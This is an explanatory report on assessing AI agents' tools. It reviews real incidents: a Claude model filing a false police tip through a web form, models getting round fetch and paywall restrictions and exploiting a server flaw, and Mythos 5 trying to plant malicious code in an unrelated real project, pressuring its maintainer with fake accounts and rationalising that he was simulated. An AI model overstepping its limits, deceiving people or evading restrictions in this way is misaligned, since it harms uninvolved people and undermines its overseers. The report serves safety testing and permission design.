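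Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the instructions did not forbid submitting forms. Listing what the model could change through the browser would probably have revealed this gap, because a browser can send a message to any organisation with a web form.

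The tip went to spam and never reached the investigators. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts this case and others into four categories. Besides submitting a sensitive form, Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact.

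Most of the failures had a common cause, which Anthropic calls "persistence". When a model could not finish a task as given, it worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. The Korean summary *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026) adds that the tasks were ordinary, such as web searches and data collection. Anthropic thinks that clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of the failures, but it also points out that people give models ambiguous tasks every day. The police tip doesn't fit the pattern well, since nothing was blocking the model.

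### The UK test incident

A more serious case happened in the same month. From 25 to 28 July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, ran 122 attempts at two cybersecurity exercises with seven models. The agents had to retrieve protected data from a simulated company network. AISI's *Incident Report* states that the test conditions were deliberately permissive, with internet access on and some safety filters off.

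In the worst run, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project unrelated to the exercise. It also created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, and AISI (2026) reports no real-world harm.

The design of the test was part of the cause. Cyber Daily reports that AISI gave the models tasks with no apparent solution, which pushed them towards more drastic approaches. AISI also had not told the models to avoid deceiving people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

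The model was also at fault. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation. They resumed the run from a summary of the agent's earlier work and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It still attacked in every run they observed, even after 16 additions. When the summary also included instructions not to attack, the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

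During the real incident, Mythos 5 had often stated, for poor reasons, that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred from a file meant for AI coding assistants that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers use such assistants. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that would let the model continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect it comes from training that favours finishing tasks, but they say their evidence is indirect.

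### How common such actions are

The answer depends heavily on what the agents were doing and what the researchers counted:

| Setting | What the researchers counted | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's July tests, Mythos 5 | Runs with unsanctioned actions | 9 of 43 (21%) |
| AISI's July tests, the other six models | The same | 1 of 79 (1%) |
| Anthropic's search of its own records | Runs that broke into outside systems | 7 in about 481 million transcripts |
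| Claude Mythos Preview under automated monitoring | Outputs that got around a restriction | Under 0.01% |

The figures for Mythos 5 come from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* gives a total of 10 runs, which leaves one run for the other models.

The seven runs belong to four earlier incidents, which Anthropic assessed in September 2026. The 481 million transcripts are a poor basis for calculating a rate, because Anthropic deliberately searched widely and included many transcripts from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. The search would also have missed milder cases.

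The last figure comes from *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's documentation for that model. The figure is per output, and a long task can have hundreds of outputs. If each output had a 0.01% chance of getting around a restriction, independently of the others, a task with 200 outputs would have about a 2% chance of including at least one that did.

In both the police tip and the UK incident, models used actuators that nobody had listed. These cases provide little evidence about unfamiliar tools, since web forms and software-sharing sites are among the things a model knows best from pretraining. They also don't establish that a model had a lasting aim of its own. In the four incidents it assessed, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight, and in some cases the models tried to stop the task. Järviniemi and colleagues likewise think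 Mythos 5 was probably trying to complete the exercise, though they say this is difficult to analyse. The effect on the maintainer would have been the same whatever the model's aim.

### Testing in an isolated copy

For `order_supplies`, the copy needs a dummy wholesaler that records orders without filling them, a dummy mailbox and simulated vents. The assessor should check that the copy is isolated by trying to reach an outside website from inside it. In the four incidents at Anthropic, the models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the tests and the connection was open.

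Good documentation matters in an assessment because poor wording can hide what an agent can do, as it did when GPT-6 Astra's login expired. If the assessor tests the tool with a one-line description, a later improvement to that description could let the agent do things that nobody has assessed.

The strongest model shows best what the tool makes possible, but it isn't necessarily the model most likely to misuse it. Järviniemi and colleagues placed eight models in 100 simulated scenarios similar to the July exercises, and measured how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

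| Developer | Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Mythos 5.1 is newer than Mythos 5 and attacked far less often. The police tip came from one of Anthropic's smaller models. An assessor should therefore test the strongest model to learn what could happen, and also every model that will use the tool.

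The two zeros in the table have different explanations. When GPT-5.5 did not go ahead with an attack, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, so it might attack if doing so were easier. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that attacking was harmful or out of scope, which is more reassuring. But the newer Anthropic models also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, and may have behaved better for that reason. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2% of its runs.

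In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated. They were, which makes its 32% result harder to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model says the setting is simulated. This seems sensible, because Mythos 5 made the same claim about a real person.

### Looking for unrequested uses

A test that checks only whether the compost arrived will miss the six heaters. Many ShellBench runs likewise failed only on safety. Before and after each run, the assessor should record the state of everything on the list from the first two steps, then look into every difference.

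Some test requests should be impossible to complete as given. For example, the wholesaler might have no compost, or the grower's card might have expired. A good agent would report the problem and stop. Requests like these are more likely to reveal misuse than routine orders are, given what Anthropic found about persistence.

Testers need to run the model, because asking it beforehand what it would do doesn't reliably predict its behavior. In the replays of the July incident, six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where they said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

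The model's written reasoning can mislead an assessor too. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads this reasoning after a run and found that it would have missed an earlier Mythos 5 incident, because it concluded from the reasoning that the target was simulated. Evidence of the effects of a model's actions is harder for the model to explain away. AISI discovered its own incident from such evidence, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems.

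### What 300 clean runs show

Suppose the assessor tries `order_supplies` 300 times, on requests that represent real use, and finds no misuse. If the true rate of misuse is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

An agent that never misuses a tool in 300 test runs could still misuse it about 1% of the time, or about 100 times in 10,000 uses. The true rate may be much lower or even zero, but 300 runs can't show that. Afsar used the same reasoning for the MCP registry sample, where none of the 194 servers were of a certain kind but the rate could still be up to 1.53%.

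A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of clean runs:

| Clean runs | Highest plausible rate | Cases in 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1.0% | About 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

Real tests usually support weaker conclusions than the table suggests. If only 30 of the 300 runs took place on simulated frosty nights, the limit for frosty nights is 9.5%. Running 30 requests ten times each provides less information than running 300 different requests once each. If the assessor notices only 80% of misuse, the limit rises from 1% to about 1.2%. If the model behaves better when a request looks like a test, the figure may not apply to real use.

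Small informal trials provide even weaker evidence. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 21% of runs in AISI's tests, and an agent with that rate would complete five runs without misbehaving about 31% of the time.

### Permissions

Instructions help, but the police tip shows how easily they leave something out, and Mythos 5 sometimes ignored an explicit one. A permission is more dependable because software outside the model enforces it. For `order_supplies`, the grower might set these:

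| Action | Permission |
|---|---|
| Read the catalogue and prices | Automatic |
| Order compost for the greenhouse, up to £50 a week | Automatic, with a record |
| Order anything else | Only with the grower's approval |
| Change the delivery address or card | Unavailable to the agent |

The wholesaler should also send confirmation codes to the grower's phone, where the agent can't read them. Limits work best when set on the account or server, because a limit in the tool's description won't stop an agent that can reach the same account through a browser.

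Software can also check each call as the agent makes it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. When it finds one, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic says its live monitors reliably catch the kind of behaviour seen in its earlier incidents.

MCP has four optional safety annotations that could help with permissions. They indicate whether a tool only reads data, whether it may destroy something, whether repeating a call has any further effect, and whether it reaches outside systems. In Afsar's sample, 72 servers annotated all their tools and 122 annotated none. A missing annotation therefore usually means the developer skipped the feature, and an operator should treat the tool as potentially destructive.

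Even when all four annotations are filled in, they leave out a lot, including whether a call spends money. A developer could honestly label `order_supplies` as non-destructive, because an order adds a record and deletes nothing. The labels may also be wrong, since the server's developer writes them.

### The costs of restriction

Restrictions on what an agent can do have drawbacks. If a greenhouse agent needs approval to close the vents and a storm arrives while the grower is asleep, the orchids may die. If it asks for approval forty times a day, the grower will probably start approving requests without reading them. And an agent that can order only compost can't order a heater when the seedlings need one to survive.

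A restriction can encourage the behaviour it was meant to prevent if it makes the task impossible and leaves the agent no way to stop. In one of Anthropic's four incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. When an operator removes an option, the agent should still have a simple way to report that it can't finish.

After the police tip and the related cases, Anthropic itself made a large tradeoff of this kind by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably detects such behaviour. This presumably makes some of the tests less realistic.

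Telling an agent less about a tool so that it has fewer ideas about how to misuse it is usually a mistake. An agent that doesn't know about the wind limit or the effects of frost is more likely to cause an accident, and one with a command line may find the manual anyway. Information about authorisation can also prevent deliberate harm. When Anthropic replayed an incident in which Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company, and added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

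In Anthropic's replays of the Mythos 5 incident, the model stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet, not when it had mere clues. A better understanding of the tool therefore prevents accidents in general and misuse by some models, but permissions have to prevent the rest. For most tools, the best policy is to document the dangers fully and restrict irreversible actions, while leaving the agent free to take actions that the grower can easily undo.

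### When to repeat the assessment

A new model can behave much worse than the one it replaces. In the simulated scenarios, the rate for OpenAI's models rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had reported the increase from testing before Astra's release. The rate for Anthropic's models fell after Mythos 5. An operator can't assume that a new model will behave better or worse, so an automatic upgrade should not give the new model access to the ordering tool until it has passed the same tests.

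Tools change too, often without notice. The operator can save a copy of every tool description and compare it with the current one each day, but this won't reveal a change in the server's behaviour if the description stays the same. The operator also needs to reassess the combinations of tools when a new one is added elsewhere in the system. If the grower had added the ordering tool first and the email account later, the email account would have let the agent approve its own large orders.

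Developers' safety frameworks mostly don't cover changes this small. Anthropic publishes a system card with each model release and a risk report every three to six months under its Responsible Scaling Policy, so neither is timed to the addition of a tool. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework also covers significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, if the earlier assessment no longer reasonably applies. A major new feature, such as general computer use, could qualify, but one customer's connection to a garden wholesaler almost certainly would not, and OpenAI would have no particular reason to know about it.
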